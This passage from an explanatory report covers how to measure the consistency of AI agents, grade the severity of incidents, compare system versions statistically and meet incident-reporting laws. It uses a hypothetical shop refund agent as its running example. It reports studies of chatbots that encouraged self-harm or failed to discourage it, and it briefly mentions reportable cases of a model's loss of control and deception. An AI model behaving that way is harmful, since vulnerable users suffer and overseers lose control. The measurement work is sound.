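Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove the randomness altogether. They ran three smaller open models at temperature zero with software that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch size. Pass^3 rose for two of the models, from 0.13 to 0.18 and from 0.15 to 0.21, and fell for the third, from 0.22 to 0.17. All three still succeeded much more often on a single run than on three in a row. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window that opens a moment late changes what the agent sees.

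Larger models can be sensitive to such details too. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 0.61 to 0.56. GPT-5's fell from 0.45 to 0.42, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed. The shop's agent works with live tools that can change in more important ways between runs. An item can go out of stock, the payment service can slow down, or an employee can edit the order.

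Unclear instructions can also make results vary. A gap in the refund policy could lead the agent to refund one item today and the whole order tomorrow. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for GPT-5, from 0.61 to 0.67 for Claude and from 0.36 to 0.38 for Kimi. They took the details from the code that checks the answers, so the new instructions were more exact than a customer's request would be.

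Agents also choose different plans on different runs, and giving them a fixed plan does not reliably help. The researchers used earlier runs to write a plan for each task and had the agents follow it. After two rounds, pass^3 had risen from 0.58 to 0.65 for GPT-5 and from 0.38 to 0.42 for Kimi, but had fallen slightly for Claude.

### Separating the agent from its surroundings

A test can pass on one run and fail on the next even when the agent behaves the same way both times, because the grader may score it differently or a server may fail.

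The shop can check the grader by saving a set of outputs and grading each one several times. Sediqin and colleagues ran their graders five times on the same saved outputs and got identical verdicts on all 108 tasks. Their graders were ordinary programs, which usually give the same answer each time. A language model used as a grader may give different verdicts on the same output, and its mistakes look like instability in the agent. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of acceptable outputs at random, an agent that always succeeds will appear to have a pass^5 of 0.77.

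Infrastructure faults can distort results even more. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for coding assistants in which a second language model plays the user. It ranked a system based on the model Kimi K2.6 last of 17, with 28.1 points out of 100. The low score may reflect an infrastructure fault rather than a weak model. In 20 of 21 written reviews of the system's runs, the tools had received badly formatted requests, which the researchers traced to a fault at OpenRouter, the service that connected them to the model. The tools mostly worked when the format was right.

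Sediqin and colleagues remove infrastructure failures before they measure stability. They discard a run if, for example, the account ran out of credit, the test environment crashed or the agent made no tool calls. The shop could write a similar rule in advance.

A run that hits a tool fault can still count as an agent failure. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) deliberately exposed agents to timeouts, refusals from overloaded services and incomplete data. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, usually with an extra tool call or two. If the shop's agent gives up after one timeout, the shop should count that as the agent's failure. It should exclude a run only if the agent had no chance to do the task, and it should still include infrastructure failures in the production failure rate.

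### What repeated tests have found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over the 24 months to mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, then tested the models again with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats.

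Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. With 26 tasks, though, a single task can noticeably change the score. If one task goes from passing all five runs to a three-two split, outcome consistency falls by almost 0.04.

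*AgentLens* shows how a steady average can hide unstable tasks. Podivilov and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 five times through 32 test points, made up of 16 coding scenarios with two kinds of simulated user. The overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs. An automatic check of the finished work gave these results:

| Passes in five runs | Test points |
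|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Sixteen of the 32 test points passed on some runs and failed on others. These counts give an average success of 0.73, a pass@5 of 0.97 and a pass^5 of 0.47. Outcome consistency is 0.59, or 0.49 after correcting for small samples, and nearly two-thirds of the variance is between runs of the same test point. The index hardly moved because some points improved while others got worse, and because the automatic check is only one of its six parts. The unstable points make up half the benchmark, although Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a small set. They chose GLM-5.1 because it was capable but inconsistent, so a stronger model's results would probably vary less.

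Stronger and newer models still give inconsistent results on hard tasks. Sediqin and colleagues examined five runs of each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, for five systems including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Depending on the system, 27% to 42% of the tasks passed on some runs and failed on others. Of Fable 5.1's 43 passes on its recorded runs, 21 were on tasks that it failed at least once in five attempts. Benchmarks like this consist of tasks near the limit of what agents can do, where success is most uncertain, so an agent that handles routine refunds should vary less.

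Measurements of instability are uncertain. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two campaigns with the same settings. The results varied on 22 of 87 tasks in one campaign and on 23 of 50 in the other, which used a subset of the same 87 tasks. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The subset may have included a higher proportion of borderline tasks, or something about the service may have changed between the campaigns. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to detect a gradual decline.

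Five runs are also too few to show that a task is stable. If an agent fails a task 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. With a 45% failure rate, the chance is still 5%. Some of the 15 points that GLM-5.1 passed every time are therefore probably unstable too.

### When variation misleads

Variation can help to sort failures by cause. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, studied an early-stage system that checks financial documents for auditors. They ran it 220 times on 120 artificial sets of documents and counted the alerts from several monitors. For each type of alert, they calculated the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

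- A monitor that checked extracted data against the documents raised about 46 alerts per run, with a coefficient of 0.02. The system was reading every document as though it were an invoice.
- Two monitors that looked for unusual gaps in the data or unusual processing times raised an average of 0.44 alerts per run, with a coefficient of 1.25. They fired in 41% of runs.
- A monitor that looked for missing documents raised exactly one alert in every run, for a coefficient of 0.

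The low coefficients indicated fixed causes, and the high one indicated an intermittent problem. The "missing" documents were hidden files from a Mac that the test software had counted as documents, giving 20 in each set instead of 10. A coefficient of 0 showed that the cause was constant, but not whether it was in the system or the test.

The alerts also failed to reveal real errors. Boston and colleagues planted one error, such as a total that didn't match, in each of 100 sets of documents and kept clean copies for comparison. The monitors' alerts looked the same with and without the errors. The system was already misreading every document, and its cross-checking stage received no other documents to compare.

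Most of these runs used different documents, so they weren't repeats of one task, and some of the variation could have come from the documents rather than the system. The coefficient of variation also rises automatically as a failure becomes rarer. A failure that occurs at random in half of all runs has a coefficient of 1, and one that occurs in 1% of runs has a coefficient of about 10. Teams therefore need the failure rate as well to judge whether one problem is more erratic than another.

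An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks. Each task includes checks that decide whether the next step makes sense. At the decision points tested with both passing and failing checks, the models took the right step 92% of the time when a check passed, but only 19% of the time when it failed and they should have stopped or changed course.

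Eighteen of the tasks required the models to change their approach. In 216 of 234 first attempts, the models calculated how well a manufacturing process met its specifications after their own charts had shown that the process was too unstable for the result to be meaningful. This count follows a strict rule that treats the forbidden calculation as a failure even if the final report leaves it out. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% acted on invalid evidence when a change of approach was needed.

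Repeating a task won't reveal an error that the agent makes every time. In the shop, an agent that always refunded the whole order for one broken lamp would have perfect outcome consistency but a pass^k of zero, so the shop should report both measures. If the test's expected answer contained the same error, pass^k would be perfect too.

Outcome consistency can fall when an agent improves. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now passes it half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, probably because they reliably failed those tasks.

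Differences in how an agent reaches an answer may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the sequence. That matters to an auditor tracing the agent's steps, but it needn't affect the customer. An agent can look up the purchase before or after it reads the refund policy and still send $40. They accept that variety is useful in some work, such as brainstorming, and let users leave the consistency of an agent's steps out of the overall score. The shop should measure whether repeated runs give the same refund and the same decision about keeping the account open, and ignore differences in the wording of the apology.

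Stable results on fixed tests may not carry over to live traffic, because customers phrase the same request differently. In Gupta's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original instructions. Its success rate fell to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the instructions and added irrelevant details and corrections. The study used only 20 tasks, with two runs of each version. Rabanser and colleagues also found that sensitivity to rewording differed widely between models and had improved modestly in the newest ones.

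The shop could measure this by writing four versions of each request and running each version five times. The agent might pass every run of "My lamp arrived broken" and fail every run of "One of the things in my parcel is smashed". Testing either sentence alone would then show perfect consistency, even though two customers with the same problem would get different refunds.

### Replaying an incident

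The shop's agent gets 2% of its multi-item refund requests wrong, or 120 out of 6,000 a month. Each request may have a 2% chance of failing, as with the erratic agent, or the agent may always fail on a particular 2% of requests, such as those involving a certain discount code, and never on the rest, as with the steady agent. We can't tell which from the production log, because the agent handles each request only once.

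The shop can find out by replaying the lamp incident 20 times. The setup is the same as for a pre-release replay, except that the shop uses the version of the agent that failed.

| Failures in 20 replays | Failure rate on this order (95% limits) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% | A fixed fault that this order triggers |
| 7 | 15% to 59% | An intermittent fault that this order makes more likely |
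| 0 | At most 14% | A rare intermittent fault, or a cause that the replay left out |

If the replay fails every time, an engineer can look for the trigger by changing one detail at a time, for example by removing the discount code or an item. If it fails only sometimes, there may be no single trigger, and a general safeguard would help more, such as a payment tool that rejects any refund larger than the price of the damaged items.

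A clean result is hard to interpret. An order with a 2% chance of failing will probably pass all 20 replays, just as it would probably have passed 20 runs before release. All 20 may also pass if the provider has changed the model since the incident, because the replays then test a different agent from the one that failed.

One incident may not represent the others. Suppose 60 of the month's 6,000 orders always fail and the other 5,940 each have a 1% chance of failing. Each group will produce about 60 wrong refunds, so about half the incidents will come from 1% of the orders. If the shop replays 30 incidents ten times each, about 15 will fail all ten times, and most of the others will pass all ten. The combined failure rate will be about 50%, even though no order has a 50% chance of failing.

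The tools' responses need the same care. Pandey describes a case in which a slow customer-profile service made a system fall back on old data. If the shop replayed a failure like that with a healthy service, the agent would pass every time, and the fault would look intermittent. If the replay included the recorded timeout, the agent might fail every time. In that case, the agent's fault would be consistent and only its trigger would be intermittent. The shop should run both versions. Recorded responses work only while the agent makes the same requests as before, so a simulated tool has to answer any new ones.

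Replays can also show where a mistake begins. Suppose the lamp case fails in 7 of 20 replays that start from the customer's first message, but in 19 of 20 that start just after the agent has written "refund due: $400" in its notes. This would mean the agent almost never corrects the wrong amount after writing it down. The engineer should then look at the steps between the order lookup and that note.

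After a repair, the shop should run the same replay again. If the lamp case failed 7 times in 20 before the repair and never fails in 20 runs afterwards, the repair has probably worked. Even if the original failure rate was only 15%, the low end of the range, an unrepaired agent would produce 20 clean runs only 4% of the time. If the case had failed only once in 20 before the repair, 20 clean runs would be weak evidence, because an unrepaired agent with a 5% failure rate would produce them 36% of the time.

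## Grading severity and weighting incidents

When the online shop counts failed cases, a lamp described in the wrong colour adds as much to the total as a wrongly closed account. To compare two versions of its agent by the harm they do, the shop needs a severity scale and a rule for combining incidents of different levels. Both depend on judgement, and choosing slightly different numbers can change which version looks safer.

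### A scale with written criteria

Many engineers start from the four levels in the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a standard for judging hazards in military systems.

| Level | Injury | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
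| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The shop can use the levels but not the amounts, because even a mistaken $90,000 refund to a wholesale customer would count as negligible on this scale. It needs criteria that an employee can check against the shop's records. It might also rename the lower three levels, since a customer may not consider a $40 loss negligible.

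| Shop's level | Customer's loss | Shop's loss | Accounts and personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (negligible) | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | Wrong detail in an account, corrected within a day |
| Moderate (marginal) | $50 to $249 | $1,000 to $9,999 | Account closed by mistake, fully restored within a day |
| Severe (critical) | $250 or more | $10,000 to $99,999 | Account closed by mistake and not restored within a day, or an address revealed to a stranger |
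| Catastrophic | Any physical injury | $100,000 or more | Data of 1,000 or more customers revealed |

An incident gets the highest level it reaches in any column. Averaging the columns instead would make an incident that revealed someone's address look milder because nobody lost money.

The customer's thresholds are lower than the shop's because $300 matters more to most customers than to a company. The last column also reflects *reversibility*, meaning whether anyone can undo the harm. For example, the shop can reopen an account but can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. The military standard similarly uses reversibility to separate critical from catastrophic environmental damage.

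When one error affects many customers, it is safer to grade each case by the harm to that customer and note the size of the event separately. Suppose the agent gives the same wrong delivery date to 3,000 customers. The shop's record has one entry per affected case, so the event already appears as 3,000 minor incidents. If the shop also graded each entry higher because the event was large, a weighted total would count its size twice. A mass release of data is an exception. The shop should record it as one event, because the number of people affected is part of what makes it catastrophic.

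One incident can also do several kinds of harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. Each incident has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater inferred from the description. Thirty ratings would be far too many for a wrong refund, but the shop's record could usefully separate direct from indirect harm. If the agent closes an account by mistake, the direct harm is the loss of access. If that also cancels a delivery of baby formula, the indirect harm may be worse.

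### Scoring possible harm separately

The lamp refund's actual harm of $360 is minor, but its possible harm of $90,000 is severe. If the shop gave each incident only one score, it would have to either ignore a near miss, such as the wholesale refund that a clerk stopped, or record a loss that never happened.

Without a limit on what counts as possible harm, an imaginative rater could grade any failure as catastrophic. The shop could define possible harm as the worst result the same failure could have had in any case like those the agent handled in the past year, given the automatic safeguards in place at the time. If the payment tool blocks refunds above $5,000, the possible harm of a wrong refund is only moderate. A clerk who happened to notice the payment doesn't count as a safeguard, because another clerk might not.

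Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries include near misses in their routine monitoring, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Near misses are usually more common than serious accidents, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. But the count depends on employees' willingness to report them. If the shop began to discipline clerks for near misses in their department, the count would probably fall even if the agent had not changed.

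Actual and possible harm should stay in separate columns, and any total should use only one column. Adding the two would count a severe loss twice.

### Checking that two people give the same grade

Written criteria still leave room for disagreement. Giudici and colleagues mention incomplete information as one reason that people rate the same incident differently. To find out how much its own raters differ, the shop can have two employees grade 100 incidents separately, without knowing which version of the agent was responsible. Suppose they produce these results:

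| | Second employee: minor | Second employee: moderate | Second employee: severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee: minor | 78 | 6 | 1 |
| First employee: moderate | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| First employee: severe | 1 | 0 | 2 |

They agree on 87 of the 100. That sounds good, but most incidents are minor, so two people who mostly wrote "minor" without reading anything would also agree often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

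Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The first employee graded 85% of the incidents minor, 12% moderate and 3% severe. The second graded 83% minor, 13% moderate and 4% severe. If both had graded at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.85 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.13 + 0.03 × 0.04, or about 72%, of the incidents. They actually agreed on 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.53 using the unrounded chance figure. Their agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

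The raters agreed least on the most serious incidents. Of the five incidents that at least one rater called severe, they agreed on only two. If a severe incident counts 100 times as much as a minor one, the choice of rater could change the month's total by hundreds of points.

The employees should discuss the 13 disagreements, rewrite the criteria that caused them and grade a new batch. After that, a second person should check every incident that the first person grades as severe, plus a random sample of the others. The sample can reveal severe incidents that the first person graded as minor, which checking only the severe grades would miss.

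A language model can assign the grades, but the shop would first have to compare its grades with employees' grades. Rabanser and colleagues used a model to judge how serious their agents' violations were, and they list this as a limitation of their study.

### Why multiplying ranks misleads

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a manufacturing method, engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ranks to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

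Suppose the shop gives an occurrence rank of 8 to failures that happen in one in 50 relevant cases, and a rank of 4 to those that happen in one in 10,000. It ranks two of its failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund on a multi-item order | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| Account closed without a request | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |

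The two failures have the same priority, but the ranks don't justify this. The first failure's occurrence rank is twice the second's (8 versus 4), but it happens 200 times as often. Nobody has established that a closed account is twice as bad as a wrong refund either. A severity rank shows only that one harm is worse than another. As Giudici and colleagues put it, ordinal grades support ranking without assumptions about the distances between levels, and multiplying the grades reintroduces those assumptions.

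The tie therefore depends on arbitrary labels. A team that ranked the harms in the same order might label the closed account 9 instead of 8, which would give it a score of 180 and put it first. A label of 7 would give it a score of 140 and put it second.

The detection rank also causes a problem, because a new alarm that cuts it from 10 to 5 halves the risk priority number, just as halving the severity rank would. That may be fair for a payment the shop can still cancel, but not for an address revealed to a stranger, because the alarm goes off after the stranger has read it.

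MIL-STD-882E uses a table instead of multiplication. Each combination of severity level and probability level has a rating of high, serious, medium or low, chosen by judgement. A catastrophic hazard is rated at least medium, however improbable it is, unless engineers eliminate it. In 2019, American and German industry groups also replaced the risk priority number in the carmakers' handbook with a lookup table.

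Such a table sorts hazards into broad groups, but the shop can't use it to judge whether 50 minor incidents are better or worse than one severe one.

### Two versions, several answers

Suppose the shop runs two versions of its agent on 100,000 cases each. Version A causes 50 minor incidents, 5 moderate ones and no severe ones. Version B causes 20 minor, 2 moderate and 1 severe. Neither causes a catastrophic incident.

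The usual way to combine incidents is a weighted sum:

Weighted total = sum over levels of (severity weight × number of incidents)

With weights of 1, 10 and 100, version A scores 100 (50 + 50 + 0) and version B scores 140 (20 + 20 + 100), so B looks worse. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, A scores 65 and B scores 36, so A looks worse.

Version A has 30 more minor incidents and three more moderate ones than version B, while version B has one more severe incident. If a minor incident has a weight of 1, version B is worse whenever the weight of a severe incident is more than 30 plus three times the weight of a moderate one. That threshold is 60 if a moderate incident has a weight of 10, and 39 if it has a weight of 3. The shop's managers may find it easier to say whether one severe incident is worse than 60 minor ones than to choose a weight directly.

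When most of the harm is financial, the weights can come from average costs. If a minor incident costs $30 on average, a moderate one $300 and a severe one $6,000, the weights are 1, 10 and 200. Managers should choose the weights before they see the results, because anyone who prefers one version of the system can find a reasonable-looking set of weights that favours it.

Rabanser and colleagues use two related scores. When an agent breaks a rule during a task, the violation gets a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. If the agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most serious violation counts. The scores are:

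Harm score = 1 − average weight of the tasks with a violation

Safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those tasks)

We can apply these methods to the shop by treating every incident as a violation. Version A's 55 incidents have an average weight of 15 ÷ 55, or 0.27. Version B's 23 incidents have an average weight of 7 ÷ 23, or 0.30. The following table compares the methods.

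| Method | Version A | Version B | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total (1, 10, 100) | 100 | 140 | B |
| Weighted total (1, 3, 10) | 65 | 36 | A |
| Worst incident | Moderate | Severe | B |
| Harm score | 0.73 | 0.70 | B |
| Safety score | 0.99985 | 0.99993 | A |

The harm score and the safety score give conflicting results because the harm score does not account for how often incidents happen. If version B caused 100 more minor incidents and nothing else changed, its average incident would be milder, so its harm score would improve from 0.70 to 0.74. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report the share of tasks without violations alongside the harm score.

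The safety score includes frequency, but it is still a weighted total. Multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by their average weight gives the total weight divided by the number of tasks. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, one severe incident, such as a closed account, counts the same as four minor ones, such as wrong lamp colours. Few customers would accept that. The score is also hard to read at production rates because both versions round to 1.000.

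Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, so better results elsewhere can't offset any decline in safety. In their airline customer service tests, agents had to check customers' identities, refuse unauthorised changes, resist attempts to bypass the rules, and charge or refund the right amount. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and severe violations were rare. For a shop whose agent sends refunds, the rate of wrong amounts is more relevant than any average across the four requirements.

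Judging each version by its worst incident avoids weights, but it penalises heavily used versions. A version that has handled a million cases has had ten times as many chances to cause a severe incident as one that has handled 100,000. The method also treats one severe incident and 50 of them as equally bad.

Separate counts for each severity level lose the least information. Readers can see from "50, 5 and 0 per 100,000" and "20, 2 and 1 per 100,000" what each version did, and can apply their own weights. But separate counts often give no overall winner. If the shop needs one, it should publish the counts first, then a weighted total under at least two sets of weights, and report whether the winner depends on the weights.

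### One severe incident against none

The comparison so far doesn't account for chance, and version A may have been lucky. A version that causes an average of one severe incident per 100,000 cases has a 37% chance of causing none in 100,000 cases.

A *Poisson distribution* describes how many rare, independent events happen in a fixed number of cases, where λ is the average number expected. The chance of no events is e^(−λ), and the chance of exactly one is λ × e^(−λ). To find an exact 95% interval, the shop rules out the values of λ that would make its result surprisingly high or low.

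For version B's single severe incident, the lower limit is the average at which one or more incidents would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 0.03

The upper limit is the average at which one or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ = 5.6

Version A had no severe incidents, so its lower limit is 0. Its upper limit is 3.7, the value of λ at which e^(−λ) equals 0.025. (The rule of three gives 3.0 because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side, instead of 2.5% on each.) The true number of severe incidents per 100,000 cases could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 3.7 for version A and from 0.03 to 5.6 for version B, and these intervals mostly overlap.

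The one severe incident in 200,000 cases is weak evidence that version B is more dangerous, because if both versions were equally dangerous, it would still have happened under version B half the time. The difference in minor incidents is much stronger evidence that the versions differ. If they were equally likely to cause minor incidents, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen less than once in a thousand comparisons.

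Large weights magnify the weakest part of the evidence. If incidents are independent, the variance of a weighted total is approximately:

Variance = sum over levels of (severity weight² × number of incidents)

The 40-point difference between the versions means very little because both scores are so uncertain. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, version B's variance is 20 + 200 + 10,000, or 10,220. Its score of 140 therefore has a standard deviation of about 101, and the single severe incident contributes 98% of the variance. Version A's standard deviation is only 23, but this understates its uncertainty because the formula assigns no variance to a severity level with no incidents. If version A's true rate is 3.7 severe incidents per 100,000 cases, its long-run score is 470.

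More cases would help to tell the versions apart, but collecting enough would take a long time. If version A continued to cause no severe incidents and version B continued to cause one per 100,000 cases, the shop would need about 600,000 cases of each, which is six months of its entire traffic per version. Version B would then have caused six severe incidents and version A none, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time.

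Near misses, failures that could have caused severe harm but didn't, can show sooner which of two versions is more dangerous. Suppose that in the same 100,000 cases, version A had 3 near misses and version B had 15. If both versions had the same underlying rate of near misses, a gap at least that wide would appear less than 1% of the time. This evidence is only useful if near misses and severe incidents have the same causes, so whoever compares the versions should read the cases to check.

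The single severe incident is still worth investigating. It is weak evidence about the rate, but it proves that the agent can close an account in that situation, and replaying the case will show how often the agent does so again.

### Ten years of driverless-vehicle incidents

Researchers tried severity weighting on real incidents in April 2026. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, took 75 driverless-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which collects them mainly from news reports. They gave each incident one of four weights:

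| Level | Weight | Incidents | Share of the weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The monthly count showed no clear trend (p = 0.775). The severity-weighted series rose slightly (p = 0.078), and a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious, though not more frequent.

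The evidence for this is weak. The p-value of 0.078 is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and negligible and minor incidents make up 96% of the total, which leaves few serious incidents to weight more heavily. The three substantial incidents are also unusually mixed. Only one is a crash, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The others are a navigation app that sent drivers towards a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

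The main problem is that Abraham and colleagues used the severity field as a proxy for physical harm, when analysts had filled it in to record each incident's effect on national security. As a result, no incident has the top grade, although the data includes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Giving just those two crashes a weight of 50 each would add nearly 100 points to the first half of a series that totals 180, which would probably turn the slight rise into a slight fall.

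Whether the incident count is flat also depends on the method. Another statistical model in the same paper, fitted to the same 128 months, showed a significant increase in incidents (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to greater visibility as the industry expanded, and say the two analyses are not directly comparable.

They recommend a scale made for the purpose, such as KABCO, which American police use to grade crash injuries from death down to property damage only. The shop could make a similar mistake if it took severity from an existing field, such as the priority its help desk gave each complaint, which might reflect how angry the customer was.

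### Why public totals need exposure data

The number of incidents in a public database depends on how dangerous the systems are, how much people use them and how often anyone reports a problem. A rising total could reflect a change in any of these.

For driverless cars, part of the exposure is known, because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles there, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. This rate is rough because some of the incidents happened outside California. It fell over time, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

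California also requires companies to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could check the public database against a more complete record. The monthly series from the two sources had a correlation of 0.12. The researchers then used each source separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.06.

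The effect of news coverage is clearest after October 2023, when Cruise stopped its driverless service following the San Francisco crash. Incidents in the public database rose over the following months because the press was paying attention, while Cruise's collisions in the state's records dropped to almost none. Anyone relying on the database might have concluded that the cars became more dangerous after Cruise parked them. Abraham and colleagues conclude that applying a formula to the counts isn't enough, and that people who know the industry have to interpret such data.

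Most AI products have no equivalent of mileage records, so researchers have to estimate exposure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, did this for American chatbot users who sought support about suicide or self-harm. Their estimates for two years were:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
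| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations with such a reply | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

More people received a harmful reply in 2025, but each conversation was less likely to contain one. A hospital preparing for patients would look at the number of people affected, while an engineer judging whether the safeguards had improved would look at the rate per conversation.

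The estimates depend on many assumptions. The conversation totals start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure to every company's chatbot. They also took the share of undesirable replies from OpenAI's tests of its own models, where it fell from about 60% to 8% during 2025. The improvement in the last row of the table therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's measurements, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, they found a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

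Entry counts in the incident databases would have given a very different impression of the harm. The OECD's database had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the risk, the remaining entries described one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they represented rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in conversations came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

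Unlike these researchers, the shop knows exactly how many cases its agent handled. It should divide the count of each harm by the number of cases in the narrowest group where that harm could occur. For wrong refunds on multi-item orders, that is the 6,000 refund requests for such orders. A rate per 100,000 cases would fall if customers asked the agent more questions about delivery, even if it handled refunds no better.

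### What companies must report by law

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues set out the reporting deadlines in that law and in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Event | Deadline |
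|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
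| California SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

These deadlines don't form a severity scale. In the EU, a power failure must be reported sooner than a death, presumably because the authorities may still be able to limit the damage. California's "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control over a model, and certain cases of deception.

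It is uncertain when the European deadlines for reporting incidents will start to matter in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for those in products that already have EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in a different chapter, so the delay does not apply to it directly. But Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. After the change, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the official guidance on incident reports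 as a draft.

Developers of general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Under the 2026 regulation, some reports on high-risk systems also go to the AI Office, including those about systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027 and uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. They add that neither state requires developers to publish their reports, so these laws will do little to improve the public totals.

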